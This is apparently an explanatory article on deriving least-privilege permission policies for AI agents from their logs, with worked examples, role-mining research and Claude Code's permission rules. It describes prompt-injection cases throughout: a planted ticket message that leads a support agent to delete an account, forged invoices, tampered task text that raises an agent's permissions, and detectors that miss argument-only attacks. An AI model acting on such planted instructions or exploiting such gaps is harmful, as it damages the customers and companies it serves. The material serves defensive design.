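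The fuller detector caught 87% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but only 21 of 57 (37%) that altered arguments alone. Zavrak suggests that a single changed file path or identifier may fall within the normal variation between runs. The sample is small, but the result fits the support agent, whose refunds to two different customers look almost identical in the log.

Sequeira and colleagues describe a similar limitation. Their judge looks for passages that give the agent instructions, so it may miss a forged invoice that looks genuine and only lists the attacker's account. A dishonest customer could likewise invent a convincing complaint and receive an $80 refund without giving the agent any instructions. The run would have the usual calls, sources and amount, so it would not be flagged, and the refund would count as evidence for a rule that allows refunds. The limits in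 that rule therefore have to contain the damage from undetected attacks.

### What a flag should do

Most flags are false and some attacks are not flagged, so a flag should not determine whether the agent gets a permission. The system should send each flagged event to a person and leave it out of the evidence for new rules until it is reviewed. The event stays in the log with the reason for the flag, so a later analysis can use it. If nobody reviews the event, the agent may lack a permission it needs, but a flagged attack will not become the basis for a rule.

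The software also has to decide how much of a run to withhold from rule writing. Sequeira and colleagues label actions individually because a hijacked run can still contain legitimate work its user requested. A cautious choice is to withhold the flagged action and everything after it in that run, since the later calls may also follow the attacker's instructions. This has little effect on common permissions, and a person can restore any legitimate calls.

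In the support agent's case, the software would send both single-use actions to a human reviewer. For report.export, the record would show that Dana asked for a report and supplied its date, so the reviewer could return the event to the evidence. For customer.delete, the record would show the message that named the customer and told the agent to delete the account. The reviewer could keep that event out of the evidence and search the log for other runs that read the same message.

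## Grouping runs, agents and permissions

After setting aside the flagged actions, the software has to decide which of the remaining runs should share a policy. Grouping runs by task lets a company write one policy for refund requests and another for monthly reports. Grouping agents by behaviour lets agents that do the same job share a policy and pool their logs, so each needs less history of its own. The software can also group permissions that agents tend to use together, so a person can approve one named bundle instead of dozens of separate permissions.

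### Measuring how similar two runs are

One common measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number of distinct items across both:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. Suppose the support agent makes three runs:

- Run 1 uses ticket.read, customer.read and ticket.reply.
- Run 2 uses ticket.read, customer.read and refund.create.
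- Run 3 uses ticket.read and ticket.reply.

| Runs compared | Shared permissions | Distinct permissions | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

With a cut-off of 0.6, the software would group the two runs that sent replies and leave the refund on its own.

Jaccard similarity gives every permission the same weight. If Run 2 had deleted the customer instead of issuing a refund, it would still score 0.5 against Run 1. The company could give risky permissions more weight. If refund.create counted three times as much as the others, the similarity between Runs 1 and 2 would fall from 2/4 to 2/6, or 0.33.

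Weights don't help with a hijacked run, because its permissions partly reflect what the attacker wanted. A run that deletes a customer because of a planted message could be grouped with genuine account closures, where deletion looks normal. It is safer to group runs by what the user asked for, then compare permissions within each group to find runs that don't fit.

### Role mining

Companies have long had a similar problem with employees' permissions. Many assign permissions to roles, such as "accountant", and then assign roles to people. Role mining computes a set of roles from a list of each user's permissions. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* (2024) defines the basic problem as finding at most *r* roles that give every user exactly the permissions they already hold.

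*Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (Tripunitara, 2024) gives an example with five users and five permissions, here labelled A to E. The example needs at least four roles: one with A and B, one with A and C, one with D and one with E.

| User | Permissions | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | AB, AC |
| 2 | A, C, D | AC, D |
| 3 | A, B, C, E | AB, AC, E |
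| 4 | A, B, E | AB, E |
| 5 | D, E | D, E |

An early algorithm by Ene and colleagues starts with a user or permission with the fewest links. In this example, it could start with D. Only users 2 and 5 hold D, and they have no other permission in common, so D becomes a role by itself. The algorithm removes those two user-permission pairs from the list and repeats on the rest. It is fast, but an early choice can split permissions that belong together, and one sequence of choices here produces five roles instead of four.

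Finding the smallest set of roles is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every input. Tripunitara's method first shrinks the input with another of Ene and colleagues' techniques. It then lists every block of users and permissions where each user holds each permission and no user or permission can be added. A solver picks the fewest blocks that cover all the user-permission pairs. The method found the exact minimum number of roles for 22 of 37 newer benchmark inputs. For one real-world input with 383,216 user-permission pairs, the shrinking step alone produced a solution with 463 roles in about eight minutes.

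On eleven harder inputs, an approximate version of the method came within 13% of the best known number of roles, while the early algorithm exceeded it by 51% to 230%. The approximate version took 1.5 to 21 hours of computing per input, compared with less than three minutes for the early algorithm.

A small set of roles is easier to review, but it doesn't ensure least privilege. Exact role mining preserves any permission that a user holds but doesn't need. Software can instead mine the permissions that agents have used, but frequent use is also a poor guide to need.

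In *PRISM*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this on three simulated benchmarks with 325 tasks and 160 tools. They applied RoleMiner, an early role-mining method, to the tool calls of agents with full access, and compared it with their system, PRISM. They also measured the "blast radius", the share of high-risk tools an attacker can reach from the most useful starting tool.

| | Full access | RoleMiner | PRISM |
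|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 64.2% | 78.2% |
| Tools per role | 45.7 | 21.4 | 9.9 |
| Blast radius | 100% | 58.6% | 15.9% |

RoleMiner dropped tools that agents used rarely but needed, and kept many risky tools because agents used them often. PRISM instead tests whether agents need a tool by taking it away in a test environment that resets after each run:

need = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

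In one example, an agent had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Without the tool for reading cloud files, its success rate fell from 0.93 to 0.05, so the need for that tool was 0.88. The agent also used a terminal in 31% of runs, but removing the terminal made no measurable difference because the agent could read copies of the logs with the file tool.

A company can use this method only if it can build a realistic test environment. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated tools returned a narrower range of results than real ones would, so the success rates may be optimistic. They also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

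### How Google Cloud's recommender works

Google Cloud's IAM recommender starts by comparing the permissions an account holds with those it used during the observation period. In an example from Google Cloud, a service account (an identity for software) held 5,069 permissions and had used four, which were for creating, deleting, reading and listing stored files. The recommender identified one more permission to keep, `resourcemanager.projects.get`, although the account hadn't used it.

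Cloud IAM Recommender deliberately keeps some unused permissions. Wang and Yadav (2019), in *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender*, explain that a user may have been on holiday and that some scheduled jobs run very rarely. A machine-learning model therefore predicts which unused permissions the account will need. The holiday reason doesn't apply to agents, but they can have rare jobs, such as the support agent's possible yearly task.

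The model learns partly from which permissions are used together. If many users of permissions A and B also used C, it predicts that another user of A and B may need C. It also uses the definitions of Google's hundreds of predefined roles, because permissions that Google put in the same role probably belong together. Finally, it uses the permissions' names. Word embedding converts each name into a list of numbers, and names with related meanings get similar lists. For example, `bigquery.datasets.get` and `bigquery.tables.list` get similar lists because both concern Google's BigQuery data service.

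To protect customers' privacy, Google removes user IDs from the training data and discards any pattern of use that is too rare. The aim is k-anonymity, meaning each record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others. If *k* were 50, a pattern found in only 49 accounts would be discarded. The filter also stops one account's strange behaviour from influencing the shared model, but it removes unusual, legitimate work too, so an agent whose job is unlike anyone else's will probably get less useful predictions. Google can adapt the model to a single organisation through federated learning, which trains a model without exporting the organisation's data.

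These predictions are based on what similar accounts did, which may not be what a particular agent needs. If most accounts that read and edit customer records also delete them, a model of this kind could keep customer.delete for an agent that should never use it. Wang and Yadav don't report how often the predictions are right. Apart from a special case for Google's own service agents, the recommender never suggests a role that increases access, so a wrong prediction can leave unneeded permissions in place but can't add new ones.

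The recommender then looks for roles that cover both the used and the predicted permissions. According to *Under the hood* (Yadav and Zhang, 2020), the recommender ranks the options by security risk and picks the least risky. Finding the smallest combination of roles is another problem that no known method solves quickly in every case, so the software prioritises patterns that recur across an organisation's projects.

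For the storage account, the recommender suggested Storage Object Admin, a predefined role with full control over stored files. Google maintains predefined roles and updates them regularly, but they usually include permissions the account hasn't used. If a common pattern in the organisation matches no existing role, the recommender may propose a custom role with only the recommended permissions. A custom role is narrower, but the company has to maintain it. The recommender stops proposing new custom roles once a project has 25 or an organisation has 100, so a company with hundreds of different agents could not rely on it to propose a separate role for each one. An administrator decides whether to apply each recommendation.

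### The cost of coarse groups

If all the support agent's runs form one group, the 2,760 runs (92%) that never issue a refund still have the refund.create permission, and an attacker could plant a refund request in any of the tickets they handle.

The company has to group runs by something known when they start, such as the subject of the ticket. It can't group them by whether they issue a refund, because nobody knows that yet. Suppose 400 tickets are about billing and all 240 refunds come from them. If only billing runs can issue refunds, the number of runs with an unused refund permission falls from 2,760 to 160.

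*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in an engineering department. With one set of permissions for the whole department, an agent summarising a README file has the same access as one investigating a failure in a live system.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much finer groups reduce the risk from agents' permissions. It used 600 invented tasks from six departments, 500 for training and 100 for testing. It gave each of 15 permissions one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31. Department limits removed an average of 8.65 points per task, or 27.9%. When a classifier also predicted each task's permissions from its description, the reduction rose to 26.15 points, or 84.4%.

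However, 23 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, and the 84.4% figure includes those mistaken removals as reduced risk. A different classifier can make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. At the settings Noyan used to compare them, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks, compared with 21% for the smaller specialised model, but granted an unneeded one in 42%, compared with 23%.

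Finer groups also mean more policies to review. When Luo and colleagues used clustering by task instead of PRISM's method to form roles, the average number of roles rose from 6.7 to 13.1. Task success barely changed, at 77.6%, while the blast radius grew to 22.8%.

### Deciding which group a new run belongs to

A policy for billing runs is useful only if the system can reliably identify a billing run before the agent acts. PRISM chooses a role with a classifier that reads only the task description, and the classifier was right 94.6% of the time. When the classifier's confidence is low, which happened in 6.8% of sessions, PRISM grants only the permissions that the two most likely roles share and asks the user to confirm any others. Perfect role assignment would have raised task success only from 78.2% to 79.0%.

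Those figures don't measure how the classifier would perform if an attacker wrote the task description. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may request broader access than the user intended. Noyan expects the classifier to grant too much access if someone tampers with the description.

The support agent is especially exposed because customers write the tickets, so anyone who mentions a double charge could move a run into the billing group and make refunds available. The agent shouldn't choose the group itself either, since a hijacked agent could choose the one with the most permissions.

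A company can base the decision on facts that outsiders can't change, such as which employee started the run or whether the payment record shows two charges. If it has to use the ticket's text, it can still set a fixed maximum on the whole agent's permissions, as Noyan does for each department. The agent could then get permission to issue a refund because of a misleading ticket, but never permission to delete customers. Rules over arguments can also limit the damage, for example by capping the size of a refund.

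### How one member's excess spreads

The simplest policy for a group grants every permission that any member has used. If the software fails to flag the support agent's one deletion, all 3,000 runs in the group get customer.delete. Likewise, if a company pools the logs of ten agents and one has been deleting records, the other nine gain permission to delete records too.

Larger groups are more likely to include such a case. If each run has an independent probability *q* of containing an unflagged improper action, the chance that a group of *n* runs contains at least one is:

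1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

With *q* at 0.1%, the chance is about 10% for a group of 100 runs, 33% for 400 and 95% for 3,000. Real attacks may not be independent, since one attacker can send the same message in many tickets. But small groups still limit how many runs get the extra permission.

A cut-off for rarely used permissions would again remove report.export too. *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models* (2012) notes that an algorithm can't distinguish an error from an intentional exception without more information. It suggests reporting exceptions to an expert, ideally ranked by how likely they are. *Bi-objective Optimization in Role Mining* also describes a "security-aware" version of role mining that never gives a user a permission they didn't already have. Applied to the permissions each agent has used, this version would stop the other nine agents from gaining the right to delete records.

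Exceptions can be handled outside roles. In *Evaluating Role Mining Algorithms* (Molloy, Li and colleagues, 2009), the output of role mining can assign a permission directly to one user. Similarly, a company could allow report.export only in runs that produce the month-end report, and leave customer.delete out of every group's policy unless a reviewer decides that a task requires it.

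## Writing a rule from a set of observed actions

After grouping an agent's runs, the software has to turn each group's actions into rules, but almost any set of actions fits several rules. The support agent's 240 refunds fit a rule that allows refunds of up to $80 and also one that allows refunds of any amount. The log doesn't show which rule the company wants, so policy miners score the possible policies and pick the one that scores best.

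### The mining objective

A general way to state the problem is to look for the policy with the lowest cost:

cost = *C* + *v* × *E* + *w* × *M*

- *C* is the policy's complexity, for example the number of conditions in its rules. A short policy is easier to review, and a long list of special cases may do little more than repeat the log.
- *E* is the number of extra actions, which the policy allows but the log doesn't contain. Raising the weight *v* produces a tighter policy. If *v* is very high, the policy copies the log and refuses legitimate work that happens to be new.
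- *M* is the number of missed actions, which the log contains but the policy would refuse. Raising *w* keeps more of what the agent did, including rare jobs and any attacks that nobody flagged. Lowering it lets the software discard odd cases as noise.

*E* and *M* only approximate over-permission and under-permission, because they compare the policy with the log and not with what the work requires. Suppose the attacker's deletion escaped the anomaly flags. A rule that allows exactly that action would add one to the complexity, while omitting the rule would add a penalty of *w*. The same is true of the month-end report, so the software writes both rules if *w* is above 1 and neither if *w* is below 1.

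### Four limits on a refund

To see how *v* works, suppose the 240 refunds include 50 different whole-dollar amounts, and the refund tool accepts anything from $1 to $5,000. Suppose the company's managers would accept refunds of up to $100, but nobody has written that down. Each dollar amount counts as one action here, and each listed amount or limit counts as one condition.

| Candidate rule | Conditions | Extra amounts allowed | Wrongly refused | Wrongly allowed |
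|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the amounts seen | 50 | 0 | The 50 other amounts up to $100 | None |
| At most $80 | 1 | 30 | $81 to $100 | None |
| At most $100 | 1 | 50 | None | None |
| Any amount | 0 | 4,950 | None | $101 to $5,000 |

All four candidates allow every refund in the log, so *M* is zero, *w* has no effect, and the choice between them depends on *v*. The value of *w* would matter for a limit of $60, because that limit would refuse any logged refund above that amount.

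| *v* | Only the amounts seen | At most $80 | At most $100 | Any amount | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 50 | 1.003 | 1.005 | 0.495 | Any amount |
| 0.1 | 50 | 4 | 6 | 495 | At most $80 |
| 2 | 50 | 61 | 101 | 9,900 | Only the amounts seen |

The $100 limit never wins, whatever the value of *v*, because it is as simple as the $80 limit and always allows more amounts that the log doesn't contain. Yet the managers would choose the $100 limit. The software could add a margin above the largest refund in the log, but a person or a written refund policy has to determine the right size for that margin.

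The formula also treats every extra action as equally bad, so a refund of $81 counts as much as one of $5,000. A company could fix this by giving larger refunds a higher weight.

### Generalising from a log

Xu and Stoller's algorithm in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* takes one logged use of a permission as a seed, writes a candidate rule for it and tries to generalise the rule to cover more of the log. For the support agent, the seed might be the $42 refund to customer C-208, who had opened the ticket. If the algorithm replaces "C-208" in the rule with "the customer who opened the ticket", the rule can cover refunds to other customers too.

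Xu and Stoller compare the task to learning from positive examples. A list of successful calls shows what the agent may do but not what it must not do. A policy that allows everything would fit such a list perfectly, so only the penalty on extra actions stops the software from choosing it. They also adapted their noise detection method to account for how often each permission was used.

A rule can also look well supported overall when part of it has no support. Suppose ten employees can ask the agent for refunds on ten kinds of ticket, which makes 100 combinations of employee and ticket type.

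| Who asks | Possible combinations | Found in the log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight senior employees | 80 | 72 | 90% |
| Two trainees | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| All ten | 100 | 72 | 72% |

A miner that uses only the total might accept a rule that lets any employee request a refund. *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (Cotrini, Weghorn and Basin, 2018) addresses this problem with a measure called reliability, which depends on the weakest sizeable part of a rule instead of its average. Trainees are the weakest part here, at 0%, so the software would reject the broad rule. A rule for senior employees averages 90% and passes if no sizeable part of it falls too low.

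According to Cotrini's doctoral thesis, *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining* (2019), the resulting algorithm, Rhapsody, finds exactly those rules that are significant, reliable and succinct. A significant rule covers enough requests, and a succinct one has no shorter equivalent. The thesis states that no other algorithm for mining attribute-based rules offered this guarantee. It also reports that Unicorn, the later method behind *The Next 700 Policy Miners*, outperforms Rhapsody.

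The guarantee covers only the log, which may not reflect what the company wants. For example, the trainees may have requested no refunds because they were on a course that month. Requiring a rule to cover several requests would also exclude the month-end report.

### Tightening an existing policy

The support agent already has a policy with 40 permissions, so the software could narrow that policy instead of writing a new one. *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter*, by Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, describes a program that does this for Cedar, a policy language from AWS. The program, Restricter, must keep the same decision for every request in the log and may not allow anything the old policy refused. In the formula, *w* is infinite, and the old policy limits the extra actions.

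Restricter works on one permitting rule at a time:

1. It collects the logged requests that the rule allowed.
2. A solver, which is a program that finds values satisfying a logical formula, produces a few requests that the rule allows but the log doesn't contain.
3. Restricter lists conditions it could add, such as a match between a property of the user and a property of the resource.
4. The solver searches the list for a condition that still allows every logged request and refuses at least one of the requests from step 2.
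5. Restricter adds that condition and repeats the process on the narrower rule, until the search has failed a set number of times.

In the paper's example, a conference system lets any member of the review committee read any paper. In the log, members read only papers in their own field, so Restricter adds a condition that the member's field must match the paper's, a single comparison in place of what could have been a long list of names.

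Real policies and logs are hard to obtain, so Wu and colleagues wrote policies for two systems modelled on Google Classroom and HotCRP, a program for managing conference reviews. They deliberately removed a condition from some of the rules, generated random logs that followed the original policy, and checked whether Restricter would put the condition back. It did so for every loosened Classroom rule but for only two of the five HotCRP rules. (The paper's introduction gives the total as six of eight, which doesn't match those counts.)

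On the other three rules, Restricter removed some over-permissions and kept most of the permissions the original policy was meant to grant. For one of these rules, both kinds of error shrank as the logs became more complete. Running time grew with the number of users and resources but hardly changed with the size of the log, which is encouraging for agents that make thousands of calls.

Restricter could probably find the condition that a refund must go to the customer who opened the ticket, if the company described each refund as a resource linked to a customer and a ticket. A dollar limit is harder because the program takes its constants from stored properties of users and resources and cannot work out a new numerical limit. If each employee's record included a refund limit, Restricter might be able to compare the refund amount with it.

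The program also treats every permitted request in the log as legitimate, so it would keep allowing the attacker's deletion unless someone first removed it from the log. Wu and colleagues intend an administrator to check each proposal, and they consider this practical because Restricter only adds conditions to the original rule.

### Asking a language model to write the rules

A general-purpose language model could also read the log and propose a policy directly. More and Sural (2025), in *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining*, tested ChatGPT and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They generated random users, resources and rules, and used the rules to decide which users could access which resources. They then gave the models these decisions and asked for a short set of rules that reproduced them.

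The first tests used 15 users, 15 resources and ten hidden rules. Gemini Pro was nearly perfect, while ChatGPT did badly on three of the five test cases and was not tested further. Both Gemini models did best when each decision was listed on its own line with the relevant properties, which is the format closest to a log.

More and Sural then increased the number of decisions from 500 to 5,000, with 20 hidden rules that allowed about 10% of the requests. The table shows the results when the models were prompted to reason step by step. Precision is the share of accesses allowed by the model's policy that the hidden rules also allowed. Recall is the share of accesses allowed by the hidden rules that the model's policy also allowed.

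| Decisions | Pro: precision | Pro: recall | Flash: precision | Flash: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 700 | 91% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,500 | 100% | 90% | 29% | 81% |
| 2,000 | 54% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 3,000 | 36% | 100% | 94% | 68% |
| 4,000 | 23% | 85% | 99% | 82% |
| 5,000 | 85% | 56% | 61% | 15% |

At 4,000 decisions, more than three-quarters of what Gemini Pro's policy allowed should have been refused. Flash was accurate at that size but used about 112 rules where 20 would have been enough, and it had failed badly at 1,500 decisions. Overall accuracy hides much of this, because a policy that refused everything would still be right about 90% of the time.

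The test was easier than working from an agent's log in that the models saw every refused combination as well as every allowed one. More and Sural also reran the prompt when a result looked anomalous and kept the better answer. Newer models may well do better, but a company can't tell whether the rules are good from how fluently they're written. Software can replay the log to find actions the rules miss, but a person has to judge any extra actions the rules allow.

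More and Sural conclude that the models are capable but unreliable. They suggest that a conventional algorithm first write correct rules and a language model then merge and simplify them. A separate program could formally check the result. This division of work seems better because the program can compare the simplified policy with the original.

### Claude Code's /fewer-permission-prompts

Claude Code's `/fewer-permission-prompts` is a small policy miner that people can already use. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists its release on April 16, 2026, under the name `/less-permission-prompts`. The miner collects read-only shell commands and read-only calls to outside tools connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking agents to other software) from past transcripts, then puts the common ones on an allowlist in order of priority.

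According to the changelog, the command proposes the list, but according to Anthropic's current command reference, it adds the list to the project's settings. A user who expects a proposal should therefore check what the command wrote to the settings file.

Two users have described the command's procedure in more detail, and both say it reads at most the 50 most recent sessions. Masaoka (2026), in *I tried having Claude Code organize the commands I always manually approve*, reports that it covers sessions from every project, includes only calls used at least three times and lists no more than 20 entries. danielart, a blogger, gives a file path for a single project's transcripts, and adds that the command groups calls by program and first subcommand, such as `git log`. Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify any of these details, and they may change between versions.

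Whether the command reads one project or every project affects who gets the permissions. If it reads every project, a tool that someone used in one can enter the allowlist of another. Teams can also share a project's settings file, so one developer's habits may become the rules for everyone who works on the code.

In Masaoka's trial, the command examined 565 shell calls and 52 MCP calls and added only four entries, all for tools that search or read documentation. It skipped frequent commands such as `grep` and `ls` because Claude Code already runs them without asking. It also left out `python3` and `docker exec`, which can run any code, and `mkdir` and `rm`, which create directories and delete files.

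The command can be this cautious because a missing entry only means the user sees another approval prompt. The agent can still request any call that is not on the list, and a person can still approve it, so the command reduces interruptions without restricting what the agent can do. To block an action, someone has to write a deny rule.

### How much a wildcard allows

Shell commands are text, so rules about them often use a wildcard, an asterisk that stands for any characters. Anthropic warns that its position matters a great deal. Suppose a transcript contains the command `git log --oneline main`, which lists past changes to a project's code. Three allow rules would fit it:

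| Allow rule | What runs without approval |
|---|---|
| `Bash(git log --oneline main)` | That exact command |
| `Bash(git log *)` | Any `git log` command |
| `Bash(git *)` | Every git command, including `git push`, which sends changes to a shared repository |

The first rule is like one that allows only the refund amounts already seen, and the last is like one that allows a refund of any amount. The two wildcard rules are equally simple and both cover the log, so a miner that ignored the extra actions each rule allows would have no basis for choosing the safer one.

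A wildcard in the middle of a rule can be just as broad. In `Bash(git * main)`, the asterisk can stand for any subcommand and any options, although the rule appears to cover only one branch. Those options include `-c`, which can make git run another program. Claude Code warns users at startup if an allow rule has a wildcard before the subcommand.

Even a command that normally only reads can have dangerous options. `find` searches for files, but `find -delete` deletes them and `find -exec` runs another program on them. Until version 2.1.113, released on April 17, 2026, a rule that allowed all `find` commands also approved these two uses. Software that reduces every logged command to its first word would make the same mistake, because it couldn't distinguish a search from a deletion.

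Rules that match a command's text can also be too narrow. Anthropic gives the example of `Bash(curl http://github.com/ *)`, which someone might write to allow downloads from GitHub. The rule fails to match if the address begins with `https` or if an option comes before the address. Anthropic recommends blocking `curl` and similar commands and using the WebFetch tool instead, because its rules can name a domain.

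The available rule language also limits which rules a miner can propose. In Claude Code, an allow rule for an MCP tool can name the tool but can't limit its arguments. If the support agent ran in Claude Code and refund.create were an MCP tool, the company couldn't write "allow refunds of up to $80" as an ordinary rule. It would need a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call and that can block it.

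### Rules that can run any code

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier replaces most human approvals, ignores some of the allow rules that users have saved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a call matching an allow rule normally runs without going through the classifier. When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code therefore drops rules known to let the agent run arbitrary code, including unrestricted shell access, wildcard rules for interpreters such as Python, and rules for package managers' run commands. Otherwise, the commands most able to cause damage would bypass the classifier. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, remain in force.

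Many users save broad rules for convenience while approving calls by hand. Someone might approve `python report.py` several times and then allow `python *`. The log contains a few harmless scripts, but the rule allows every Python program the agent can write, including one that deletes files or sends them to a stranger. Counting the extra actions such a rule allows isn't very useful, because there is no practical limit to them.

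Allowing only `python report.py` is much safer but may not be enough. If the agent can edit `report.py`, it can change what the command does. The company would also have to stop the agent from editing the file, or keep requiring a person to approve each run.

Anthropic acknowledges that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete. Its documentation describes another case, `Bash(devbox run *)`, which allows any command after `run`, including one that deletes everything in the current folder. It recommends naming the inner command too, as in `Bash(devbox run npm test)`. When one program can launch another, software that writes rules from a log should likewise treat each inner command as a separate action and never replace it with a wildcard.

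## How many runs and how many days are enough

An observation period is measured in both runs and days. With more runs, you learn more about how the agent handles its usual work, and with more days, you are more likely to see rare and seasonal tasks. The support agent's log covers 3,000 runs in 30 days. If the company had instead run the agent on 3,000 test tickets in one afternoon, it could have learned as much about replies and refunds, but probably nothing about the month-end report.

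Common actions show up in the logs quickly. The agent issues a refund in 8% of runs, so the chance that *n* runs contain no refund is 0.92^*n*, which falls below 5% at 36 runs. At 100 runs a day, the company would almost certainly see a refund on the first day. It would need about 9,000 runs, or 90 days, for a 95% chance of seeing an action that occurs in one run out of 3,000.

### Where the 90-day settings come from

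AWS's policy generator can read up to 90 days of CloudTrail events. AWS recommends the shortest possible range, but only to reduce processing time, and its tutorial uses the last seven days. A busy account may not be able to use all 90 days, because AWS also limits each policy to 100,000 log files and 25 GB of data (*IAM Access Analyzer quotas*). An account that writes more than about 280 MB of logs a day would reach the size limit before 90 days.

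Google Cloud's recommender also uses at most the latest 90 days of data, and by default it makes no recommendation until it has all 90. *Configure role recommendation generation* explains how to lower that minimum to 30 or 60 days, for projects only. Google Cloud warns that a shorter period might make the recommendations less accurate, but it doesn't estimate by how much.

Neither company's documentation gives evidence for choosing 90 days. *Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies*, a paper on Amazon's science website, also uses 90 days of CloudTrail requests as its example. It assumes that a policy should allow only the permissions observed while an application was running, so the policy would deny any legitimate action missing from those 90 days of requests.

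*Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) compared observation periods of different lengths, using 4.7 million AWS log events from 38 people at one software company over 16 months. Sanders and Yue mined a policy from each period and tested it on what the users did immediately afterwards. The score in the table reflects both the needed and unneeded permissions a policy granted, and a perfect policy would score 1.

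| Observation period | Score |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.9963 |
| 15 days | 0.9985 |
| 30 days | 0.9993 |
| 45 days | 0.9991 |
| 60 days | 0.9987 |

Thirty days of data did best, but only slightly. Longer periods generally produced policies that granted more of the permissions users later needed, but also more that they didn't. How the software generalised mattered more than the length of the period. With 30 days of data, Sanders and Yue's method granted more of the permissions users later exercised than a simpler method did with 120 days, because the simpler method only copied permissions each user had already exercised.

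These results don't transfer directly to AI agents. Sanders and Yue left out the events that software generated, because those were "very consistent" and easy to write policies for. An AI agent is also software, but it can make different tool calls when it repeats the same task. The scores are also averages over many test periods, so a policy that failed only at a yearly task would score only slightly lower.

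### Figures for AI agents

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learned rules for two agent applications, a research assistant and an IT support tool, from 60 ordinary runs of each. The rules covered the order of tool calls, the text of their arguments and numerical limits such as processing time. On 80 new ordinary runs, the rules wrongly refused eight, or 10%. Four of these had unusually long inputs or processing times. The other four followed workflows missing from the original runs, and the researchers concluded that they needed a broader sample.

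Abaev and colleagues also tried learning from fewer runs. With ten runs, the software wrote a pattern for the file-writing tool that accepted any text, but with 60 it wrote a much narrower one. A short log can therefore make the rules too loose as well as too strict, because a few unrelated examples may have nothing in common except that they are text. The researchers didn't measure wrongful refusals at each sample size, so their results don't show whether 60 runs are enough or how much 200 would help.

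Ben Naim (2026), in *Runtime-Derived Least Privilege for AI Agents*, says that the behaviour of a stable agent with a fixed prompt template and few tools settles within seven days, while 30 days may not be enough for an agent that writes code. He gives no data for either figure, and he is a vice president at ARMO, which sells software for deriving least-privilege policies. He suggests that observation can stop when the agent shows fewer than about one new behaviour a day, such as a new network destination.

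That limit is too loose for the support agent, which uses six permissions in the whole month. It uses four of them often enough that they appear in the first day or two. After that, the rate of new permissions would drop below one a day, and the company could stop observing weeks before the month-end report.

Ben Naim also proposes a minimum for each action. For a stable agent observed over 14 days, he would write a rule only for behaviour that occurred more than five times in more than three sessions, and would list the rest for review. Claude Code's `/fewer-permission-prompts` reportedly requires an action to appear only three times in the 50 latest sessions. Counting sessions doesn't guarantee a minimum number of days, since a busy programmer could start 50 in a week.

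### The chance of missing a rare action

Suppose an action occurs at random, once every *T* days on average, and the company observes the agent for *W* days. If we divide the period into *n* short intervals, the chance that the action falls in any one of them is about *W*/(*nT*). The chance that it falls in none is (1 − *W*/(*nT*))^*n*. As the intervals become shorter, this approaches:

chance of missing the action = e^(−*W*/*T*)

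| Average time between uses | Missed in 7 days | Missed in 30 days | Missed in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week | 37% | 1% | Almost never |
| A month | 79% | 37% | 5% |
| A quarter | 93% | 72% | 37% |
| A year | 98% | 92% | 78% |

To have a 95% chance of seeing an action at least once, the company has to observe for about three times the average gap between occurrences. That is about ninety days for a monthly action and three years for a yearly one.

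The formula assumes that the action is equally likely on any day and that one use doesn't affect the chance of another. Scheduled jobs break the first assumption, which can help the company. Any 31 consecutive days include a month-end report, but 30 days can miss it, for example from August 1 to August 30. A 90-day period that starts at a random time still has about a 75% chance of missing a job that runs on a fixed date each year. If staff know the date, they can plan for the job without calculating a probability.

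When actions come in bursts, the second assumption fails and the formula understates the chance of missing an action. Suppose the support agent cancels duplicate orders 12 times a year, all during one outage. The average gap is about a month, so the formula gives a 5% chance that 90 days of logs will miss the action. The real chance is 78%, because the outage happens only once a year.

Yelp's *TTL as a Service* (2018) describes similar cases in a system that looks for permissions nobody has used for a set number of days. Such a system treats permissions needed only in emergencies or once a quarter as stale. For periodic tasks, Yelp suggests either making an exception or removing the permission and having the user request it again each time. Whether to remove an emergency permission depends on how quickly someone can get it back. An agent that works overnight may have nobody available to restore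 it.

### What 3,000 runs can rule out

The number of runs gives a different kind of limit. If an action occurs in a share *p* of runs, the chance that it is absent from *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a permission doesn't appear in a log of 3,000 runs, the company can be 95% confident that the agent uses it in fewer than about one run in 1,000. A permission used at that rate or more often would appear in at least 95% of logs this size. At 100 runs a day, the agent could still use the permission about once every ten days.

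The 0.1% limit applies to one permission that the company chose before looking at the log. With 40 permissions to check, it is more likely that at least one fairly common permission was absent by luck. A cautious correction divides the 5% by 40, which raises the limit to about 0.22% for each unused permission.

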